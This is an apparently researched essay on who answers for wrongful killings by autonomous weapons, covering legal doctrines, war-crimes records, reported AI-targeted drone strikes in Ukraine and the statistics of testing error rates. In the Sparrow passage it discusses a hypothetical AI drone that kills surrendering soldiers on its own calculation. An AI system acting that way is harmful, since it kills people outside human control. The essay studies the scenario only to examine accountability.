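The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people of intentional and reckless attacks on civilians, but ordinary negligence was not enough for a conviction. The International Criminal Court usually requires more than recklessness. Its prosecutors must show that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

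### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that machines that learn will cause harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have some alternative.

The instructions for an ordinary product pass control from the maker to the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody using a candle expects that.

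Matthias thinks learning machines fit neither case. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer chose a suitable method and wrote the code correctly, but the decision also depended on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so an error does not prove that anyone built it badly. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic.

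Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a drone with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The drone has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when a drone does it.

Sparrow first considers the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the drone could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the drone learns and makes its own choices, its programmers will be unable to predict or control some of them. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

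The commanding officer could be held responsible for launching the drone despite knowing the risks. Armies already hold an officer who orders artillery fire responsible, even if a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to punish an officer for a choice that the officer's orders did not determine.

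The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that nobody can be morally responsible unless it makes sense to punish them, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. An army could dismantle the drone or cut off its power, but a victim's family would hardly think that justice had been done. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If engineers built a machine that could suffer as people do, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, and armies would lose one of their main reasons for using machines.

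Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control everything they do but are too immature to bear full blame. He concludes that using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the punishment. He believes that armies have a duty, even to their enemies, to ensure that someone can answer for each death, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the person was killed.

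### How much control a commander has

Sparrow's argument is about a drone with beliefs and aims of its own, which no existing weapon has. He says that the autonomous weapons of his time were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. His argument therefore does not show that nobody can be held responsible for what today's weapons do.

A weaker version of the problem does apply to them. An artillery officer knows roughly how far shells scatter and can check on a map whether there is a school within that area. An officer who launches a drone with a neural network has no comparable way to work out which objects it might mistake for a tank, especially in a town unlike those in the training data. Both officers accept a risk, but only the artillery officer can estimate its size. Armies can prevent learning during use, the problem Matthias stresses most, by freezing the software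 before a mission and testing every update, but this does not make a neural network easier to understand.

Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer, arguing that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will not fail. This is true, but people often bear responsibility for risks they know only as averages. If a weapon strikes a wrong target in one of every 100 attacks on average, and an official approves 1,000 attacks, the chance of at least one such strike is 99.996 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The official cannot know which attacks will go wrong, but can be almost certain that some will, and can reduce the number by approving fewer attacks or demanding a better weapon.

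It is therefore fair to hold officials responsible for the error rate they accept, but accepting it does not make them murderers, because the law of war allows attacks that carry some risk to civilians.

### What criminal law can reach

Existing law covers the worst uses of autonomous weapons. A programmer who sets a weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime, and so does an officer who orders its use for that purpose. An officer who sends a weapon into a crowded city, knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, is at least reckless. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is less troubling here, because in many legal systems an adult who uses a child to commit murder is guilty of the murder. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* summarises the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on whether existing doctrines could fill the responsibility gap.

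Scholars most often propose extending the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for their troops' crimes if they had effective control over the troops, knew or should have known of the crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Even with human troops, convictions are hard to obtain. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose men had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. They held that the trial court had misjudged what measures he could have taken from a distance.

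The doctrine of command responsibility does not apply well to machines, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot form the intent that a crime requires. A commander also cannot punish a machine. Legislators could remove these obstacles by making commanders liable if they should have known that a weapon was likely to attack civilians and did nothing about it.

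They would still have to decide what counts as a warning. If a drone fires on a bus, an officer using the same model elsewhere arguably has more reason to worry than if a soldier in another unit had fired, because the drones run identical software. But the officer can act on the warning only if someone passes it on.

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses that doctrine to define meaningful human control. Miller argues that commanders must be able to understand a weapon's abilities and limits, restrict at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. On this view, an officer need not approve each attack, but one who ignores the weapon's known limits, or keeps using it after an unexplained attack, has failed in a duty that a court can examine. Victims gain little from this standard after a first failure that nobody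 could have foreseen, but a second failure is much harder to excuse.

Holding commanders liable for what they should have known amounts to punishing negligence. A few states, including the Netherlands, already allow prosecutions for war crimes committed through negligence. Critics reply that lethal accidents are so common in war that almost every commander would become a criminal, and that prosecutors would choose cases for political reasons. It would also be odd to imprison an officer for carelessly launching an autonomous drone but not for carelessly ordering an artillery barrage that killed as many people.

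The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who buy weapons more responsible for foreseeable failures in testing and legal review. This suits autonomous weapons because many decisions about them are made during procurement, and a lieutenant cannot retest the software. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among many people. But each person's share may then be too small to prosecute. None of these proposals covers a failure that nobody could have foreseen, because negligence requires a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

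In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapons do. This "blank check" responsibility, as they call it, would cover such failures. It also answers part of Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person volunteered. A defence minister who had made this promise would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before approving a weapon, and could resign if it killed civilians. But prison would still be hard to justify for someone who took every reasonable precaution, because promising to accept punishment does not make a person guilty.

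### When the state pays

Under international law, a government is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whichever soldier or official made the mistake. If its forces break the law of war, it owes full reparation. The victim's family therefore does not need to identify a programmer who was at fault, and the government can usually pay more than any individual could.

A government is legally responsible for a killing only if it broke a rule. Launching an autonomous weapon at a crowded market without checking the area, for example, breaks the duty to take precautions. But if an army tested the weapon well, checked the area and could not have foreseen the failure, it may have broken no rule. Crootof (2022) argues in *War Torts* that this accountability gap is built into the law of war and predates autonomous weapons, because nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many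 civilians suffer.

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order payment, such as careless driving that injures someone. Crootof proposes "war torts", under which states would have to pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. Families would not need to prove fault. Prosecutors could still bring war crimes charges in the same case if there was evidence of guilt.

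| Remedy | Reckless launch | Negligent launch | Failure nobody could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes trial under existing law | Possible in some courts | Rarely possible | No |
| Command responsibility extended to machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Champagne and Tonkens' advance promise | Someone answers | Someone answers | Someone answers, without guilt |
| State responsibility under existing law | State owes reparation | State usually owes reparation | Doubtful |
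| Crootof's war torts | State pays | State pays | State pays |

States have accepted liability without fault for machines before. Under a 1972 convention, a state pays for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not negligent. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. But satellites seldom cause such damage, while a state at war might face thousands of claims, many of them in territory where nobody can check the facts.

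Crootof expects war torts both to compensate for civilian harm and to give states a reason to reduce it. The strength of that reason would depend on how much states had to pay for each death. Suppose a weapon wrongly kills ten people a year, and a software improvement costing $500,000 a year would halve that number. At $200,000 per death, the improvement would save $1 million a year in compensation, so a government that considered only money would buy it. At the $6,000 per death the United States paid in Kunduz, it would save only $30,000, and the same government would not buy it. Low compensation could even lead governments to treat wrongful deaths as an ordinary expense.

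The larger problem with war torts is enforcement, which would depend on states agreeing to be sued. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and in 2012 it confirmed that national courts generally cannot hear claims against a foreign state for what its forces did in war. American law bars claims arising from combat. In 1992, a US appeals court rejected claims by relatives of Iran Air 655's victims against both the US government and the makers of Aegis. States may pay more willingly if payment does not imply guilt, and the United States paid on those terms in the Iran Air case.

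### The operator who takes the blame

The responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish warns of the opposite danger, that blame will fall on a person who had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

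One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and handed control to the pilots without warning. They put the plane into a stall. The stall alarm stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept, and restarted when a pilot correctly began to lower the nose. Much of the public criticism was about the pilots' errors. Elish does not deny these errors, but she argues that designers had given the pilots a confusing role and little practice at flying the plane by hand.

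A later crash shows that the law can follow the same pattern. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators criticised her, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had set up the car so that its emergency braking was disabled when the computer was driving.

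Vasquez neglected a real duty, so blaming her was not unfair in itself. Elish worries that the case against the person at the controls is the easiest to make and may end the search for causes. A targeting officer with 20 seconds to approve each strike would be in a worse position than Vasquez, because even full attention might not reveal the mistake. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow also doubts whether a pilot remains responsible for an attack based on false information from an AI system.

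Armed forces have not always held operators responsible. American commanders punished nobody after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the downing of Iran Air 655 or the Kabul strike.

Iran punished the people most directly involved after one of its crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran said the crew had misaligned its radar, mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and fired without permission. In 2023 a Tehran court sentenced the unit's commander to at least ten years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. Many of the victims' relatives called the trial a sham and wanted to know why senior officials had left the airspace open to airliners hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases.

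### What happens when people kill unlawfully

The best evidence on how often the American military punishes war crimes comes from a database that the New Yorker published in September 2024. Two of its reporters, Madeleine Baran and Parker Yesko, spent four years compiling it, as they explain in the podcast *A New Database of Possible U.S. War Crimes* (McBrien, Baran and colleagues, 2024). It covers 781 possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan, with more than 1,800 alleged victims, according to Noon Post's Arabic translation of the New Yorker article. The military had investigated every case in the database.

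Investigators dismissed at least 65 per cent of the cases because they did not believe that a crime had occurred. In 151 cases, or 19 per cent, they found probable cause to believe there had been a crime, or concluded that the use of force broke the rules or was unjustified. The New Yorker identified 572 alleged perpetrators in those cases, and courts or commanders had convicted 130 of them, or 23 per cent. Fewer than one in five appear to have received a sentence of confinement, and the median sentence was eight months.

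These figures cover only people the military itself had reason to suspect. Because nobody knows how many killings went unreported, the figures do not show what share of all unlawful killings led to a conviction. The cases also include prisoner abuse and other crimes that an autonomous weapon would not commit.

The missing records could bias the results in either direction. According to Noon Post's translation, the military withheld records of cases that ended in acquittal or dismissal, and often destroyed them. If many of those suspects are missing from the count, the true conviction rate is lower. The military also treated many lesser punishments as private personnel matters, so some people who look unpunished may have lost rank or pay. The Lever reported that a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found 47 reports of alleged war crimes. Central Command was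 responsible for 46 of them, and its officials appeared to lose or misplace such records routinely, according to The Lever.

US Marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha on 19 November 2005. The military charged eight Marines but later dropped the charges against six, and a court-martial acquitted a seventh. The last, the squad leader, pleaded guilty in 2012 to negligent dereliction of duty and lost rank. Nobody went to prison, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024).

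Australia investigated its own special forces more thoroughly. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, led a four-year inquiry and reported in November 2020 that he had found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents in Afghanistan. He implicated 25 current or former soldiers and said that none of the killings had happened in the heat of battle. He recommended that police investigate 19 people. The government set up a special investigator's office to build criminal cases.

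By November 2025, five years after the report, prosecutors had charged one former soldier, Oliver Schulz, with murder as a war crime, and no court had convicted anyone of the killings. In 2023, a judge in a civil defamation case found that another soldier had been involved in the murder of four Afghans, which the soldier denies. A civil finding requires only that something is more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators also had to find witnesses in Afghanistan, which the Taliban had since taken over. The low number of charges may partly reflect these difficulties, and later prosecutions could raise it.

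Other forms of accountability came somewhat sooner. Brereton recommended that Australia compensate families without waiting for convictions, and the government created a scheme in 2024. That year it also stripped medals from several officers who had commanded the troops, although the inquiry had found no evidence that they knew about the killings. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls this kind of internal process administrative accountability and argues that people debating autonomous weapons have overlooked it. An army would not have to prove a crime to remove an official who approved a badly tested weapon.

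Many autonomous weapons are best compared with air strikes rather than with soldiers who murder prisoners. The roughly 1,300 Pentagon assessments that Khan obtained included no findings of wrongdoing, no disciplinary action and fewer than a dozen payments to survivors. In July 2016, American forces mistook houses near the Syrian village of Tokhar for Islamic State "staging areas", bombed them and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan's article, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes "scant accountability". People chose those targets, so human control did not by itself prevent a gap in accountability.

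### Machine logs as evidence

Supporters of autonomy sometimes argue that machines will make investigations easier because they can record what they do. A good log would include the raw sensor data, the label and score for each object, the threshold, the software version, the commander's limits, and every button the operator pressed. Soldiers' memories are less exact, as the *Vincennes* inquiry found, and soldiers can lie.

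Investigators of the Uber crash used the car's logs to identify a specific fault that engineers could correct. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was about to cross the car's path.

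They could find that fault because people had written the rule that discarded her path. If the error lies inside a neural network, the log may show only that the network gave a bus a score of 93 per cent for "tank". Investigators can then rerun the software on the same image, covering parts of it to see when the score falls. Nobody can repeat a soldier's decision in this way. The test might show that a shadow beside the bus caused the error, but investigators need the original image and the exact software, not just a log of labels and scores.

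Even a complete log is little help in judging guilt. It can show that an officer set a search area of 40 square kilometres, but not whether he knew that refugees were there. Investigators would need the emails, test reports and intelligence he had seen. Sparrow thinks the victims' relatives deserve someone's reasons for the killing, which a log also cannot provide. Those reasons would have to come from the people who chose to rely on the network, because the network only performs a calculation.

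A Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so the evidence in its log is lost unless it has already transmitted the data. An enemy can prevent the transmission by jamming the Harpy's radio. Miller's requirement that commanders be able to investigate unexpected actions would therefore affect how engineers design such weapons, as well as what officers do after an attack.

Who can obtain a log may matter more than what it contains. An independent federal agency with legal powers to obtain evidence investigated the Uber crash. In war, the army that carried out the attack usually holds the log and can classify, withhold or delete it. Schulz is charged over a killing in 2012 that another soldier's helmet camera recorded. The Australian military had earlier accepted that the shooting was in self-defence, and the public did not see the video until the Australian Broadcasting Corporation showed it in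 2020.

As a partial remedy, the army could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each log soon after a mission. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the log. This would let the army keep the contents secret while preventing it from altering them unnoticed. The army could still refuse to release the log, so victims would also need a court or inspector with the right to see it. The same measures would improve investigations of piloted drones, which already record video.

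### Possible and actual accountability

Human control makes accountability possible when the person had enough information and time to decide. If that person knowingly chose to kill someone, a court has a suspect whose knowledge and intentions it can examine. This gives human control an advantage over using a weapon whose failure nobody could have foreseen. Sparrow's condition for a just war is that someone *can* fairly answer for a death, so an army of human soldiers might meet that condition even if it never held a trial.

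The record gives little support to the other claim, that human control delivers accountability. After mistaken attacks, American investigators have repeatedly found that those involved acted in good faith. Even when investigators had reason to believe that someone had committed a crime, most suspects escaped conviction. If an autonomous weapon replaced people who would have gone unpunished, it would not reduce the number of people punished.

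Even when armies seldom punish wrongful killings, the possibility of prison may make some soldiers hold back, although nobody has measured how often this happens. Governments can also improve how these killings are prosecuted. Since December 2023, independent prosecutors in the US military, rather than commanders, have decided whether to bring murder charges. Reforms like this can't identify a guilty person when a death results from a failure that was nobody's fault.

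Governments could largely preserve the possibility of holding someone responsible for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. They could require a named official to approve the weapon's test results and a named commander to approve the area, time and types of target for each mission. Prosecutors would then know whose decisions to examine. States could pay compensation without waiting for prosecutors if they agreed to pay without proof of fault. Requiring someone to approve each attack would give prosecutors one more person to investigate, but they would still need the evidence and the independence to use it.

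## What combat use and testing can show about error rates

To show that autonomy causes fewer wrongful deaths, someone would have to count how often autonomous weapons and people each attacked something they should have spared, in similar situations and out of a known number of chances. The war in Ukraine has produced two widely reported cases of drones that may have selected their own targets, but no such count.

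### The drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he made the claim at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. There they switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Pilots later flew other drones over the area to see the result, which Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Channel 24's *Автономний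 український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*.

Kokhanovskyy is the only named person who vouches for the test. Aero Center had no part in it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, so he was not advertising his current company's product. But he has said he would like to use fully autonomous weapons, which Ukrainian rules forbid. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Nobody has published a video of the attack. The later flights showed bodies and a wrecked truck in the area, but on an active front these could have had another cause.

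Even if the account is accurate, it provides little evidence about errors. The ten drones are known to have killed about two soldiers and hit a truck, and nobody has said what else they hit. The others may have struck wrecks, wounded men or bare ground. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said of the area. If so, civilians were safe only because the planners had picked a place where they expected to find none. The test would then show that people had chosen the area well, but not whether the software could tell soldiers from civilians.

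### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian outlet's summary of that investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone chose its own target. It was one of about six Molniya drones flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Molniya drones that investigators recovered had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also contained small, unencrypted Nvidia computers, so the experts could read the stored terrain images and the code.

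Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna might follow a programmed route to a fixed point. The code is therefore the most important evidence. According to the experts, the code showed that developers had trained the software to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

Everyone who examined the code was working with the Ukrainian authorities, who have an interest in the finding. The American reporters saw two similar drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer they photographed was its product. But the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outlook India reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting. The recovered drones are good evidence that Russia is testing such weapons, but the evidence is weaker that the drone that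 killed the three people was selecting its own target.

People had already made most of the choice of target. Operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, according to The Insider, and developers had decided which objects it should look for. At most, the software had to pick out a tank once the drone arrived. The drone never reached a tank because it failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded there.

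Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". They also chose the place, a city petrol station where civilians were likely to be. Russian forces seem to have attacked petrol stations as a matter of policy. A week after the strike, *Следом прилетает ракета* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru, quoted a military analyst who described a campaign against petrol stations up to 100 kilometres away and praised the resulting fuel shortage. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use makes an effective contribution to military action, and even then an attacker must consider the people there.

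A pilot steering the same drone at the same tanks would have endangered the same people. The software apparently contributed to the deaths through a navigation error. Nobody had told the drone to attack that building, so the strike was an unintended engagement, but it is not evidence that the software mistakes civilians for soldiers.

It also gives no error rate, because nobody outside the Russian military knows how many of these drones flew. Zakharchenko (2026) reported in the Kyiv Post article *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that large numbers of them were over the city three days before the strike, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing them there since May. One fatal crash in 50 flights would be a rate 100 times higher than one in 5,000.

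Selective publicity makes Russian drones look more error-prone than they are and Ukrainian drones less so. Ukrainian investigators find the Russian drones that come down in Ukrainian cities, but they rarely get to examine one that destroyed an ammunition truck behind the front. A Ukrainian drone maker has reason to publicize a test that killed enemy soldiers and to keep quiet about one that killed a civilian. Adding up more such reports would not produce a reliable error rate.

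### Why hit rates do not measure wrongful attacks

The figures most often quoted in favour of AI-guided drones are hit rates. CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in the think tank's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone attacks from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Breaking Defense reported the estimate in March 2025. The improvement is plausible because jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last seconds of flight, and a drone that steers itself does not need that link. But the standard for success is loose. Bondar adds that the precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

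Most of these drones are semi-autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in 2025 that Russian and Ukrainian drones used machine learning for limited tasks, such as navigating without GPS and staying locked on a target that a person had usually chosen. The technology spread to small short-range drones in 2025 and to larger, longer-range drones in 2026, according to Trench Art. Janes reported that the Russian state news agency Tass quoted a security source in September 2026 as saying that most Ukrainian drones attacking targets inside Russia follow pre-programmed routes, while people still control some of those sent against high-value targets.

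A drone scores a hit when it reaches the object it was aimed at, even if that object was a school bus that the operator mistook for a troop carrier. Suppose operators misidentify four in every 100 targets. If 15 per cent of 100 manually steered drones hit, they destroy 15 objects, of which an average of 0.6 are misidentified. If AI guidance raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, 100 drones destroy 75 objects, of which an average of three are misidentified. The same number of drones therefore destroys five times as many wrong objects.

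Better guidance can still protect civilians from stray drones. To destroy 75 objects, the operators in this example would need 500 drones with manual steering, of which 425 would miss, or 100 drones with AI guidance, of which 25 would miss. In a town, 400 fewer stray explosives could save more people than accurate hits on wrong targets would kill. The hit rate alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger, because that also depends on where stray drones land and how often operators choose the wrong target.

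### A fair comparison

The choice of denominator for an error rate can determine whether soldiers or autonomous weapons look better. In a hypothetical example, soldiers fight in a crowded town while autonomous weapons operate in an area that nearly all civilians have left.

| | Soldiers in a town | Autonomous weapons in an almost empty area |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians encountered | 1,000 | 20 |
| Civilians attacked | 10 | 2 |
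| Lawful targets encountered | 100 | 500 |
| Lawful targets attacked | 80 | 450 |
| Share of attacks that were wrong | 11% | 0.4% |
| Share of civilians encountered who were attacked | 1% | 10% |
| Share of lawful targets missed | 20% | 10% |

The share of attacks that were wrong is 25 times higher for the soldiers than for the weapons. But a civilian within range of the weapons is ten times more likely to be attacked than one within range of the soldiers. If a government moved the weapons into the town because of their record, and they kept attacking one civilian in ten, they would attack 100 of the 1,000 civilians there. A fair comparison therefore has to test soldiers and weapons on the same missions and count errors per opportunity, meaning each time a person or a weapon could have attacked something it should have spared.

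A comparison of human operators and autonomous weapons also has to count the lawful targets that each failed to attack, because a rocket launcher left alone may kill someone. The same program will produce different results on cautious and aggressive settings, so evaluators should compare wrongful attacks when the humans and the program engage the same share of lawful targets. Otherwise they may mistake a higher firing threshold for better recognition.

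A fair comparison also requires that the people and the program have the same information. If soldiers watch a blurred video while a program receives clear radar data, the result will mostly show which sensor is better. That may be useful to a defence ministry choosing between two complete systems, but it doesn't justify taking the decision away from people, who might do just as well with the radar data.

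One way to meet these conditions is to record the sensor data from a large exercise in which the organisers know who every person is. Evaluators could then give the same recordings to experienced crews, to the software alone, and to crews advised by the software. They would allow each the same time to decide and would not reveal how many of the people were civilians. Evaluators would also know the true number of mistakes, which nobody knows in a real war.

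The choice of recordings matters as much as their quality. Evaluators could replay the data from the *Vincennes* to see whether a program would have spared the airliner, but a test made up of famous human errors would favour the program. It would leave out the thousands of airliners that warship crews correctly ignored, some of which the program might have attacked. A test made up of images that already fooled the program would be just as unfair to it.

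Crews in a replay are in no danger, so replays miss the human errors that fear causes. A recording also cannot respond to what people or weapons do, for example by showing a driver stopping after a warning shot. Live exercises with actors allow this but are expensive and produce few cases. No armed force is known to have published a comparison that meets these conditions. According to Glavcom, the British researcher Anthony King told New Scientist that human control was still more effective at this stage of the war in Ukraine, but this was an expert opinion, not a measured difference.

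### How many trials it takes

Wrongful attacks may be rare, and it takes many trials to show that something is rare. Suppose a weapon encounters *n* civilians in tests, attacks none of them, and has the same probability *p* of making the mistake each time. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Statisticians find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record by setting this chance at 5 per cent:

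(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.) After 300 clean trials, evaluators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000. If all ten drones near Bakhmut had attacked lawful targets, and each attack had been a fair and independent test, the true error rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent. (The rule gives 30 per cent, because it is slightly too high for small numbers.)

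A single mistake makes the task much harder.

| Wrongful attacks in the trials | Upper limit on the error rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

A weapon also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. A manufacturer might repeat the test until the weapon passed, so evaluators have to fix the number of trials beforehand and report every attempt.

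To show that a weapon makes fewer errors than people, evaluators must also measure the people's error rate. If soldiers wrongly attack 3 per cent of the civilians they encounter and a weapon attacks 1 per cent, evaluators need about 770 encounters for the soldiers and the same number for the weapon to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, they need about 7,800 for each. The Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were far too few for such a comparison.

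Computer simulation can produce 3,000 trials overnight, but they may not be independent. Suppose engineers run 100 variations of an attack in each of 30 simulated villages. If the software always succeeds or always fails in a given village, the 3,000 trials are only as informative as 30, and zero errors would show only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. Simulated villages also contain only what their designers thought of. Live trials can reveal whether the simulation is realistic, but running thousands of them is too expensive.

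### Why a good result goes out of date

The rule of three applies only to the weapon that engineers tested, in situations like those in the test. New software in effect makes it a different weapon, because the error rate can change. In Shaya's experiments, adding training images of some vehicles made recognition of the others worse, and trials of an old version cannot reveal such a change. Engineers can easily rerun recorded cases on the new version, but over time they will tend to adjust the software until it passes those cases, and they will then need new ones.

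Ukraine's experience suggests that updates will be frequent. CSIS reports that recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage but constantly needs new battlefield data as the enemy adapts. Small Wars Journal notes that armed forces built their procurement rules for equipment that changes little during its service life, whereas software can change what a weapon does within a week. An army that updates its drones every week cannot repeat 3,000 live trials each time, so it has to use either outdated software with a known record or current software that has hardly been tested.

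New enemy tactics can raise a weapon's error rate above its tested rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a weapon has a tested error rate of 1 in 1,000 in familiar situations. The enemy then starts moving troops in ambulances and civilian cars, and in these new situations the weapon wrongly attacks 20 per cent of civilians. If one encounter in 20 is of the new kind, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.1 per cent plus 0.05 × 20 per cent, or about 1.1 per cent, which is 11 times the tested rate. The enemy also has a reason to make such encounters more common, because each wrongful attack discredits the attacking army. Soldiers would make more mistakes too, but they can learn of the tactic and adjust to it the same day.

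Results do not carry over well from one type of weapon to another either. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one military AI system often do not apply to others, because the systems do such different things. The same is true of praise, since a good record for drones that intercept other drones in the air, where there are few civilians, provides almost no evidence about a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town.

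### The comparison with driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars have faced the same statistical problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that such cars were safer than human drivers. The American traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. It would take about 11 billion miles to show that their death rate was 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test drives alone before selling them.

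Since then, companies have put driverless taxis on the road in a few cities and collected data from them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, published a study in 2025 of 56.7 million miles without a driver. Its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance on similar roads. By September 2025 Waymo had reached 127 million miles and put the reduction at about 90 per cent. The company did these calculations itself, but a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo also found fewer injuries, with 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers.

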